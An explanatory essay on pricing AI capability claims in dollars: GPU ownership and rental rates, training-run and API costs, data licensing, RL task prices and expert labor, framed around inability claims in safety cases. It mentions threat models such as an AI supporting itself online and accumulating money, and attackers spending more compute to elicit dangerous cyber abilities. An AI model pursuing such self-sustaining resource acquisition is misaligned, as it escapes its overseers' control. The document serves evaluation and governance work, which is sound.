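# Stating AI Capability in Dollars: Converting Compute, Data, Labor and Access into One Budget

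## What it means to state a capability at a price

A priced capability claim is a statement of what an AI model can or cannot do for a given sum of money at the prices of a given date, such as "The model cannot do this for under $10,000." Such claims matter most for dangerous tasks, like breaking into a computer network, because they help people judge whether a developer should release the model and who could misuse it.

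Someone with a budget can spend it on repeated attempts, since a model that fails on the first try may succeed on the fortieth. They can also train a specialised version of the model, buy data that it lacked, or pay a person to do the step it gets wrong. Once all of these are stated in dollars, we can ask how much the cheapest working combination costs.

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Programs usually send requests to a large commercial model through an interface called an API, and the provider that runs the model usually bills by the token. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.30 and $1.20. Anyone with a copy of a model's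 weights, the numbers that training produces, can instead run the model on chips rented by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip. Either way, the money buys test-time compute, the computation a model uses to work on a task after it has been trained.

### Inability claims

An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot do a specified dangerous task. It usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define inability strictly, as the system being unable to do the task "even absent any safeguards". They observed that developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly.

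*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning in steps. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained the model. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the dangerous tasks either. In one example, the worry is an AI that supports itself on the internet and accumulates money, and the proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Next, the developer fine-tunes the model, training it further on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, in case ordinary prompting has missed an ability. If the model still fails, and the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers would be, the developer concludes that the model is not dangerous.

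That last "if" is hard to establish, because every evaluation has to stop somewhere. The evaluator caps the tokens, makes a handful of attempts, spends some weeks on prompts and tools, and records a failure. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have truthfully reported that every model failed. At the Opus 5.5 prices above, 30 million tokens cost between $120, if all are input, and $600, if all are output.

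Attackers can buy more than tokens. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe capability gains that come from outside the base model: more test-time compute, better surrounding software or narrow fine-tuning, and scarce assets such as a secret collection of software flaws. Many of these gains are cheap compared with training a frontier model. They also report the objection that the base model still limits what these gains can achieve, and that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people can reach a dangerous outcome as the general level of capability rises, even if the maximum stays the same. The objection and the reply are compatible. Some models would fail some tasks at any budget, but we can't tell from a failure at one budget whether another $500 would have been enough.

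The statement "The model failed our test" is incomplete unless it includes the conditions of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the inference budget, the tools and the method of access among the background conditions of any evaluation, which anyone interpreting the result needs to know.

Writers on safety cases know about the gap, and they mostly address it by describing the attacker's resources without putting a figure on them. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users, which means working out who those users are, their probable resources and their motivation. They also ask for a margin of safety, measured by the difficulty of the tasks the model can already do. In the 2024 template, Goemans and colleagues let the thoroughness of the testing depend on the attacker.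 Light testing may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, while a nation state calls for the best available methods and may still have data that the evaluator has never seen.

Company safety policies also leave attackers' resources underspecified, and a price is one way to specify them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, quotes one developer's commitment to extrapolate its testing resources to those available to the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on that criterion and noted that it could give more detail about those resources. By 2026, Goemans and colleagues were describing a shift among developers from asking what a model can do to asking what an actor "with given resources" can get out of it over a given timespan.

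### The cheapest bundle that works

The price of a capability is the smallest total of price times quantity, over all the bundles of resources that achieve the task at a stated success rate. In symbols:

C = min { w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ : s(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ≥ p }

The x's are quantities, where x₁ is compute (GPU-hours, or tokens from an API), x₂ is data, x₃ is hours of human labor, and x₄ is access, meaning accounts, licences, credentials or anything else that lets the buyer in. The w's are their unit prices on a stated date. The function s gives the probability that a bundle of these inputs, used in the best known way, gets the task done before a stated deadline. The threshold p is the success rate that the claim requires, say 80%. "Min" selects the cheapest bundle that satisfies the condition after the colon, and C is what that bundle costs.

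The success rate s describes the whole campaign, not a single attempt. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries can be part of a bundle that succeeds 80% of the time, given enough independent tries and some way to recognise the one that worked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task must be done within a month with 80% reliability. Running a general model repeatedly through an API would cost $9,000 for tokens and $1,000 for someone to check the output. Fine-tuning a freely downloadable model would cost $2,000 for rented chips, $1,500 for data and $2,500 for an engineer's time. A contractor would do the job without AI for $8,000. The price of the capability is $6,000, because fine-tuning is the cheapest route. An evaluator who gave up on the API route after spending $2,000 could truthfully report that the attempt failed, but it would be false to say that the task cannot be done for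 under $10,000. If token prices then fell by two thirds, the API route would become the cheapest at $4,000 in total, although neither the model nor the task had changed.

This is why the definition replaces "can it?" with "for how much, and by when?". Under this definition, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A method that reliably works for $6,000 proves that the price is at most $6,000, but a failure at $6,000 rules out only that method at that spend, because the price is the minimum over every bundle, including those that nobody on the evaluation team thought of. Clymer and colleagues make the same point without prices, arguing that a developer can show that a dangerous ability exists by demonstrating it, whereas showing its absence is much harder.

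The idea comes from the economics of production, where a cost function gives the least spending that yields a given output at given input prices. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) traces its version for language models to Farrell's 1957 work, which separated two ways a producer can waste money. A producer is technically inefficient if it could cut some input without losing output, and price inefficient if it buys the wrong mix of inputs given their prices. Evaluators are technically inefficient when clumsy prompts and poor tools waste tokens, and price inefficient when they spend the whole budget on tokens although a little fine-tuning would have gone further. In either case, they spend more than the minimum cost of the capability.

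Farrell's producers turned inputs into output predictably. Erol and colleagues also draw on a 1977 extension by Aigner and co-authors that lets output depend partly on chance, which suits a model that solves the same problem on some tries but not others. They compute the expected cost of one correct answer, which is infinite for a model that never succeeds. They then include hiring a human expert among the options, so the lowest expected cost is finite as long as some expert can do the task at some wage.

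Including the human matters for safety because a task can be affordable even if the model doesn't lower its price. If a contractor will do the job for $8,000, the outcome costs at most $8,000 whether or not the model exists, and the model contributes only the reduction from there. Erol and colleagues call this reduction the gain, which is the lowest price without the new model minus the lowest price with it. In the invented example, the gain is $2,000. If the contractor had charged $5,000, the gain would have been zero at the original token prices, but anyone with $5,000 could still have had the task done. A priced claim about a model should specify whether the figure is the price of the outcome or the amount by which the model lowers it.

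All of this assumes that everything in the bundle is for sale to the person in question, which isn't always so.

### Whose dollars

Yang and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 had an average API cost of $1.93 per task on 30 command-line tasks and around 10 cents or less per task on mathematics, programming and app workflows. At those rates, the evaluator spent about $82 on one pass through all 350 tasks. That figure describes the size of the experiment. Opus failed 17 of the 30 command-line tasks, and the $82 total doesn't show whether spending another $2 or another $200 on each would have solved them.

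The formula defines what an attacker or an ordinary user would have to spend, which can be more or less than the evaluator spent. An attacker may need only one success against one target, whereas the evaluator ran hundreds of tasks. Attackers can also copy existing work, since a recipe for the software around a model spreads freely once it is known (Goemans and colleagues, 2026). But an attacker may have to pay for things that a test environment provides for free, such as accounts or staying undetected. Some researchers have studied attackers' costs directly. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase of past cyberattacks to find where AI help would matter most. Attackers also have different amounts to spend, so a single budget cannot represent them all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*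 (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls for results at large budgets, to show what well-resourced actors could achieve, and at small ones, to show what is open to everybody else.

The developer has already paid for training by the time a model is on sale, and a user contributes to that cost only through whatever the provider adds to the token price. Training cost enters an attacker's budget directly only if the attacker has to train a model. People use it as a rough guide to how capable a model is, and the two are connected, but it doesn't give the price of any particular capability. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that each order of magnitude of compute saved in training takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute to make up. A model trained with a tenth of the compute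 therefore needs roughly 25 times as much compute in use to perform equally well, though the rate varies from task to task.

### Why money and not some other unit

Evaluators more often count arithmetic operations, tokens or hours than dollars. Each works well enough for one kind of resource, but even then the units need converting. McFadyen and colleagues found published test limits stated in tokens, turns and wall-clock hours, and had to convert them all to tokens to compare them. GPU-hours have a similar problem because chips differ. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log their computing in GPU-hours, but under their scheme the hours must be weighted by chip type before they are added up.

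Token prices can also be misleading, though less obviously, because a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task and solve fewer tasks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, output tokens from GLM-5 cost $3.20 per million, less than a sixth of the Opus 5.5 price. Yet GLM-5 cost about 10 cents per programming task and solved 66% of the tasks, while Opus 5.5 cost under 3 cents per task and solved 93%.

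None of these units can account for a dataset or an afternoon of somebody's time, but money can, because all of these things have prices. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, says in a note on metrics that comparing an AI agent's spending with a person's requires a common unit, such as dollars. People also budget in money, so we need to know the price of compute to tell whether a criminal with $5,000 can afford 10^21 operations.

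Prices change, so a dollar figure is of little use without a date and a statement of whose prices it uses. Even the time of day matters, since DeepSeek's off-peak rate is about half its peak rate. A dollar figure can also suggest false precision. Goemans and colleagues, in the 2024 template, chose a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because they thought a number would suggest a rigour that the field did not yet have. That caution applies fully to anyone who reads a price as a measure of danger, but less to the price itself, provided that the figure comes with its task, success rate, deadline and date, and that readers do not take "nobody has found a way to do it for less" to mean "it cannot be done for less".

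## Pricing compute: chips, training runs and API calls

Compute is the easiest of the four resources to price, because chips have a market and API providers publish their rates. Even so, in late 2026 an hour on the same type of chip could cost $2 or $12, depending on the supplier and the terms. A buyer can own chips, rent them or pay a provider to run the model, and each option needs its own conversion to dollars.

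### Owning chips

An owner pays for a chip once and uses it for years, so the hourly cost depends on how many hours of work the chip does:

cost per used hour = purchase price ÷ (years in service × 8,760 × share of hours in use) + running costs per used hour

A year has 8,760 hours, so a $40,000 chip that stays in service for four years and works 70% of the time provides 24,528 used hours, which cost $1.63 each before power. The cost per used hour rises to $3.26 if the chip works only 35% of the time, or to $2.17 if it works 70% of the time but its owner replaces it after three years.

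A chip can't run without a server, so the purchase price should include one. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) puts a single H100, the Nvidia chip that most price comparisons use, at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, without a server. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a price of about $450,000 for a DGX H200, a server with eight H200 chips, the successor to the H100. That is $56,250 per chip, or $2.29 per hour of use on the same assumptions.

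Power adds little to the cost of running a chip. The DGX H200 draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, a little under 1.3 per chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, assumes that US data centers pay 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and adds 14% to the power draw for cooling and other overheads. At those rates, the electricity to run one chip at full power costs about 12 cents an hour.

Networking, buildings and staff are harder to assign to a single chip, so it helps to start from a whole data center. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses, and servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. To add the upfront and annual costs together, Epoch AI multiplies most of the upfront cost by a capital recovery factor:

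r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This is the yearly payment that repays one dollar over n years at interest rate r. It covers wear on the equipment and the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. The simple $1.63 calculation leaves out that return. At an interest rate of 8%, the factor for a four-year life is 0.302, so the $40,000 chip costs about $12,080 a year, or $1.97 per used hour. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

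Epoch AI's method puts the cost of the whole facility at $8.5 billion a year. Based on its inputs, electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If the same ratio holds for the slightly older GB200, which Epoch AI modelled, each chip costs about $17,700 a year. At 70% use, that is $2.89 per used hour, including power, networking, buildings and staff.

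The least certain input is how long the chips last. Epoch AI calculates that the annual cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. A chip's useful life depends more on how long people will pay to use it than on when it breaks. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts had recently criticised cloud companies for assuming a six-year life, and that demand for old chips then surged.

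Cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the gigawatt measures server power or total facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The second figure is lower because cooling and other overheads use part of the facility's supply.

### Renting chips

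The basic conversion is GPU-hours times the hourly rate, but it is difficult to decide which rate to use. Renters do not have to estimate how long a chip will last, but they pay for the owner's profit and pay more when chips are scarce.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures of H100 rental prices for mid-October 2026. An index of actual transactions at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53. The largest cloud companies charged more. Amazon's price that month for H100s booked and paid for in advance was $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found that most offers of a single H100 on demand fell between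 $2 and $7 an hour, but the most expensive eight-chip servers cost $12.29 per chip-hour. Capacity that the provider may interrupt could cost less than $2.

A job that needs 5,000 H100-hours would cost $13,700 at the transaction price, $29,850 at Amazon's and $61,450 at the top of the range.

Advertised prices are a poor guide to what large buyers pay. SemiAnalysis explains that most rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts. Neoclouds prefer terms of at least a year, and AI companies often sign for four or five. On-demand providers tend to keep prices fixed for months, so when demand rises, chips run out before prices go up. In early 2026, on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip. A small buyer with a one-week project pays roughly the advertised rate, if chips are available at all, while a company with a year of steady work can get the contract rate.

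Renters on contract also pay for hours when the chips sit idle. At $2.35 an hour, a renter who uses the chips 70% of the time pays $3.36 per used hour, which removes most of the saving compared with the advertised $3.53. Below about two-thirds use, renting by the hour would be cheaper.

GPU rental prices rose during 2026. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the middle half of one-year H100 contracts at $1.50 to $2.05 an hour in January and $2.10 to $2.70 in April. Many people had expected prices to fall because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand from AI agents, openly downloadable models, and image and video generation, and to a memory shortage that made new servers more expensive.

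Prices kept rising in the autumn. On October 1 the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and for the newer B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put implied rental prices by November 28 at $2.95 for the H100 and $9.52 for the B200. The price of the H200 had risen 14.7% in a week, so a claim that depends on newer chips may need a more exact date than the year.

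That B200 price is more than three times the $2.89 that, by the rough calculation above, a large owner would pay for a chip of the same generation. Rental rates can therefore badly overstate what a task costs a company that runs its own data centers, but they better reflect what everyone else would pay.

### From operations to the cost of a training run

Developers and regulators usually describe the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Converting that into money requires one more step:

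GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

The "share of peak achieved" differs from the share of hours in use. A chip can be in use all day and still do well under half the arithmetic it theoretically could, because it spends some of that time waiting for data.

Estimating the price of a training run from its operation count requires knowing the arithmetic format, which can change the price by a factor of two. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If a run achieves 40% of that, 10^26 operations take about 69 million GPU-hours, which would cost $190 million at $2.74 an hour. The same chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who could train the model in that format at the same efficiency would pay $95 million.

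The last step in pricing a training run is to multiply its GPU-hours by an hourly price. In the best-known example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its December 2024 technical report that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the final stage, which makes it useful to people, took 5,000.

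DeepSeek stated in its report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and small-scale experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries, and the $2 was an assumed rental price for the chips, not what DeepSeek paid for them. In January 2025, many commentators ignored these limits and compared the figure with American companies' entire budgets.

The run used a cluster of 2,048 chips for the equivalent of about 57 days. At ChinaTalk's price for a DGX H200, the 256 servers needed for that many chips would cost about $115 million. This is consistent with the $5.6 million figure because the servers would still be useful after the run, but a developer who can't rent a cluster would need the $115 million before starting.

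In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, at $294,000, for about 147,000 H800-hours at the same $2 an hour. R1 started from the finished V3 model, so this figure covers only the added reasoning. Including the V3 run brings the total to $5.87 million. Anyone can download V3, though, so $294,000 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to repeat only the R1 step.

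### The final run and the full program

The estimated cost of even a single training run depends on the accounting method. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates what developers spent on the hardware itself by multiplying the chip-hours in a run by the value the hardware lost each hour, then adding energy. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train. In the AI Index for 2024, Stanford University and Epoch AI used cloud rental prices and estimated $78 million for the same model.

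Neither figure includes staff pay. For four well-known models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated research staff pay, including company shares, and found that it made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. A developer may be able to use its chips very efficiently only because it employs expensive engineers.

Experiments and failed runs can cost more than the run that produces the final model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a minority going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as testing ideas at small scale and training models that OpenAI never released.

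Outsiders can rarely separate these items. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but this includes the cost of serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it divides its compute among uses, which would make a full-program estimate much easier.

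The right total depends on what the spender already has. A company inventing a new kind of model pays for the whole program, including the ideas that fail. A competitor that follows a published recipe can skip many of the experiments and pays for the final run plus its own mistakes. A group that downloads a finished model pays only for what it adds. An attacker can choose the cheapest of these routes.

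### Errors in outside estimates

Most leading developers do not publish how much compute they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. In December 2026, Anthropic provided an unusual check on these estimates. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026).

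Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under the H100 assumptions above, renting the compute for each of those runs would cost less than about $190 million, which is under 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models used considerably less compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the numbers would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, which is why laboratories tend to keep them secret.

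The forecaster Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. Nesov later corrected the hardware figure to about 25,000 H100s in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Nesov could not observe the training run directly. The estimate had to fit other guesses, including the model's size, how efficiently the chips ran and Anthropic's profit at its API prices. After the disclosure, Nesov had to change several guesses together, reducing the parameters used per token from 650 billion to 450 billion, halving the training text per parameter and switching the assumed format from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The revised guess implies roughly a quarter of the operations but half of the chip time, because 16-bit operations take about twice as long. The size of the error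 therefore depends on whether we measure it in operations or in dollars.

Nesov's new figures are still guesses. Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its 2026 models, and Nesov expects that the largest used more than 10^26 operations. The statement also concerns only one company, so halving every estimate for every developer would be a mistake.

An estimate that is too high is dangerous because it makes a capability look harder to reproduce than it is. The forum user backslashN raised this worry about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. If training a frontier model takes less compute than the drafters assumed, smaller, unmonitored groups of chips become a threat sooner. People who treated DeepSeek's final training run as its whole budget made the opposite mistake of underestimating what it takes to develop such a model from scratch.

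### Paying for API calls

Users of an API pay by the token, so the bill for a task is:

bill = new input × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price + tool fees

Input is everything the program sends to the model, and output is everything the model writes. For models that reason before they answer, providers generally bill the reasoning as output even when the user never sees it, so a one-word answer can be expensive.

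A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so at each step of a long task an agent's software normally resends the whole history, including the instructions, the model's earlier messages and the results of every command. Caching lets the provider store its processing of the unchanged text and charge less when that text is sent again. When Anthropic introduced caching in 2024, it charged a tenth of the normal input price to read stored text and 1.25 times the normal price to store it.

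Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to Opus 5.5, at the list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000. The agent also makes 30 web searches at a cent each, which was Anthropic's rate when it launched its search tool in 2025. With the 2024 caching rates, the bill looks like this:

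| Item | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated input | 10,692,000 | $42.77 | $4.28 |
| New input | 208,000 | $0.83 | $1.04 |
| Output | 50,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Web searches | – | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | 10,950,000 | $44.90 | $6.62 |

The agent and its tools produce fairly little text, so about 98% of the input consists of tokens the model has already processed. Caching cuts the bill by 85% without changing the model or the work it does. A run that an evaluator reports as costing $45 without caching could cost an attacker less than $7 with it.

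The cost of a run grows faster than its length, because each extra step resends a longer history. Doubling the run to 200 calls and 60 searches more than triples the total, to about $170 without caching and $21 with it. Multiplying a short run's average cost per step by the number of steps in a long run therefore underestimates the long run's cost. Developers can limit the growth by having the software replace old history with a summary, but this risks losing a detail that the agent needs later.

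The saving also depends on how quickly the agent works. Providers delete stored text after a period without use, which was five minutes by default in Anthropic's original scheme. If a command takes ten minutes to run near the end of the task, some 200,000 tokens have to be stored again, which costs about $1 instead of 8 cents. Ten such delays would more than double the $6.62 bill.

For these reasons, an average price per token doesn't transfer well from one job to another. SemiAnalysis reported that its staff used billions of tokens in one week of early 2026, at an average of about $5 per million. In the example above, the average is $4.10 per million without caching and $0.60 with it. Counting each type of token separately is a better way to price a new task.

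Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the API and calculate the cost per token by dividing the hourly cost of the hardware by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Eight H100s rented at $2.74 an hour each cost $21.92 an hour. A million tokens then cost $1.22 if the chips serve many requests at once and produce 5,000 tokens a second in total, or $12.18 if they serve only a few and produce 500. Commercial providers can keep their chips busy by combining requests from thousands of customers. A lone user with one task can't, and may therefore find the API cheaper even though its price includes the provider's profit. A flat monthly subscription may be cheaper still, though it has no fixed price per token.

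## Pricing data, hired labor and access

Unlike chips and tokens, data, labor and access often have no published rates, because the seller sets a price for each buyer and may refuse to sell at all. Pricing them therefore takes more judgement, and the price depends more on who is buying.

### What a dataset costs

The "price of data" can mean the fee to license an existing dataset, the cost of making an equivalent one, or the charge for looking up a single fact. These can differ by a factor of thousands, so a budget has to specify which one it uses.

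Most license fees are secret, though journalists have reported some of the largest. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. That May, The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's deal with the newspaper owner News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. In late 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use one book for three years, with half going to the author.

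The best-known sum per book comes from a legal settlement rather than a license. In July 2026 a US judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was legal but acquiring them from pirate websites was not, so the $3,000 settles a claim about how Anthropic got its copies. That ruling also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them, which costs far less.

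*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute, with virtually no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That works out to $2.14 per thousand words. Even at that rate, the text would typically cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

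Kandpal and Raffel meant the estimate to be low. Their method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, or about $800 per thousand words. The figures support their point about how much unpaid work goes into a model. But the figures don't measure what a developer has to spend, because developers copied most of the text from the internet for almost nothing. Replacement cost belongs in a budget only when the buyer can't copy or license existing data.

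A 70,000-word novel could therefore cost a developer $5,000 to license, perhaps $20 to buy and scan, or nothing to download illegally, with the risk of a $3,000 bill later. Having someone type out a new novel of that length would cost $150 by Kandpal and Raffel's method. Someone already planning a crime will probably download the novel illegally.

### Making data that doesn't exist yet

If a model can already do something similar to the task, it can produce training data cheaply. *Writing-RL* (2025) gives the cost of a dataset for teaching a model to write long texts. Four commercial and open models produced reference answers for $608.71 in API fees, of which $375.52 went to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most expensive. Generating and scoring other answers took about 76 GPU-hours, which would add roughly $208 at the H100 rental price of $2.74 per hour. The researchers could reuse the dataset in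 every later training run. This method helps little with a rare dialect that no model understands.

Developers pay people much more to build tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts and training reinforces what worked. The tasks are often set in an environment, such as a replica of a website or an office program. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter around the start of 2026, gathered prices from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a very complex one could cost $20,000. A good replica of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging service, could cost about $300,000.

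SemiAnalysis reported that simpler website replicas cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. A developer pays for a replica once and can reuse it to train later models, so the cost per task depends on how many tasks share the replica. If tasks cost $500 each, a $20,000 replica raises the cost per task to $600 when 200 tasks share it and to $2,500 when only ten do.

Some of the tasks will be useless, because a model that always fails or always succeeds at a task learns nothing from comparing its attempts. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. Graders also have to withstand cheating, and getting them right takes many rounds of checking.

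*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, which sells such tasks, argues for paying more per task. Barber and Denain cite the company's estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so saving $500 on a task that turns out to be flawed is a bad bargain. Mechanize values the compute at the API price of xAI's Grok 4, on the grounds that xAI could have sold the same compute to customers. If customers didn't want to buy it, the flawed task wasted less money than Mechanize assumes.

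### The price of one query

Looking up a fact can cost less than a cent. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a budget for buying financial data one request at a time. On 76 questions about live markets, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.7 cents per question on data and $2.20 on its own tokens. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, spent 1.1 cents on data and 1.5 cents on tokens, so data made up over 40% of its bill.

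$8,000 would buy 800,000 lookups at a cent per query. That is plenty for a project that needs a few facts, but training a model may require the whole collection, and sellers often forbid customers from rebuilding it through individual queries.

An agent can also pay more than it needs to. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, simulated sellers asked for a second payment for data that the agents had already bought, and the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. (The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway through which they tested the models.) The sums were tiny, but paying twice doubles the price of the item.

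### Why data has no single market price

Any number of people can use the same dataset, and copying it costs almost nothing, so a seller can charge for it only as long as law, secrecy or a contract stops copies from spreading. Oil, by contrast, has a market price because one barrel is much like another and two people can't burn the same one.

Buyers also struggle to judge what they are getting. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that people can't know the value of information until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. In practice, buyers look at samples, rely on the seller's reputation and negotiate.

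Two founders of companies that build environments told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. At that rate, a task that sells to several developers for $500 each would cost $2,000 to $2,500 if sold to only one. A seller who expects six customers would earn more from non-exclusive sales, which would bring in $3,000.

Once someone buys exclusive rights to a dataset, everyone else has to make their own data, use a worse substitute or steal it. An evaluator who trained a model on exclusive data may therefore have reached a capability in a way that an attacker can't buy. An attacker with stolen data may also have a cheaper way to reach it than any that evaluators tested.

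### Hired labor

The basic conversion is hourly pay times hours, but the total has to include everyone who makes the work usable:

labor cost = hours of work × hourly pay + recruitment + management + checking

Annotators, who label or write training data, earned around $1 to $50 an hour, according to estimates for 2023 cited by Kandpal and Raffel. Experts earn more. Mercor, which supplies them to AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid them over $85 an hour on average. Evaluators also hire experts to set a human baseline for comparison with a model's performance. For RE-Bench, its 2024 set of AI research tasks, METR paid experts about $1,855 on average for an eight-hour attempt, or roughly $230 an hour.

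Checking the work can cost nearly as much as doing it. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. For example, contractors may secretly have a language model do the job, which defeats the purpose of paying for human expertise. One way to check a task is to have a second expert solve it without seeing the answer.

In a hypothetical example, experts write 100 tasks, each taking five hours at $85 an hour. Their pay comes to $42,500, or $425 per task. A second expert spends two hours testing each task, which adds $17,000. Management costs $6,000 and recruitment $3,000, for a total of $68,500. If the buyer rejects 20 tasks, the remaining 80 cost about $856 each, roughly twice the $425 paid to write one.

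Buyers who use a supplier also pay its profit margin, and Barber and Denain found that developers were bringing more of this work in-house partly to avoid it. But a supplier can put together a large team faster. One supplier featured in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* provided 2.5 million hours of expert work in one quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers.

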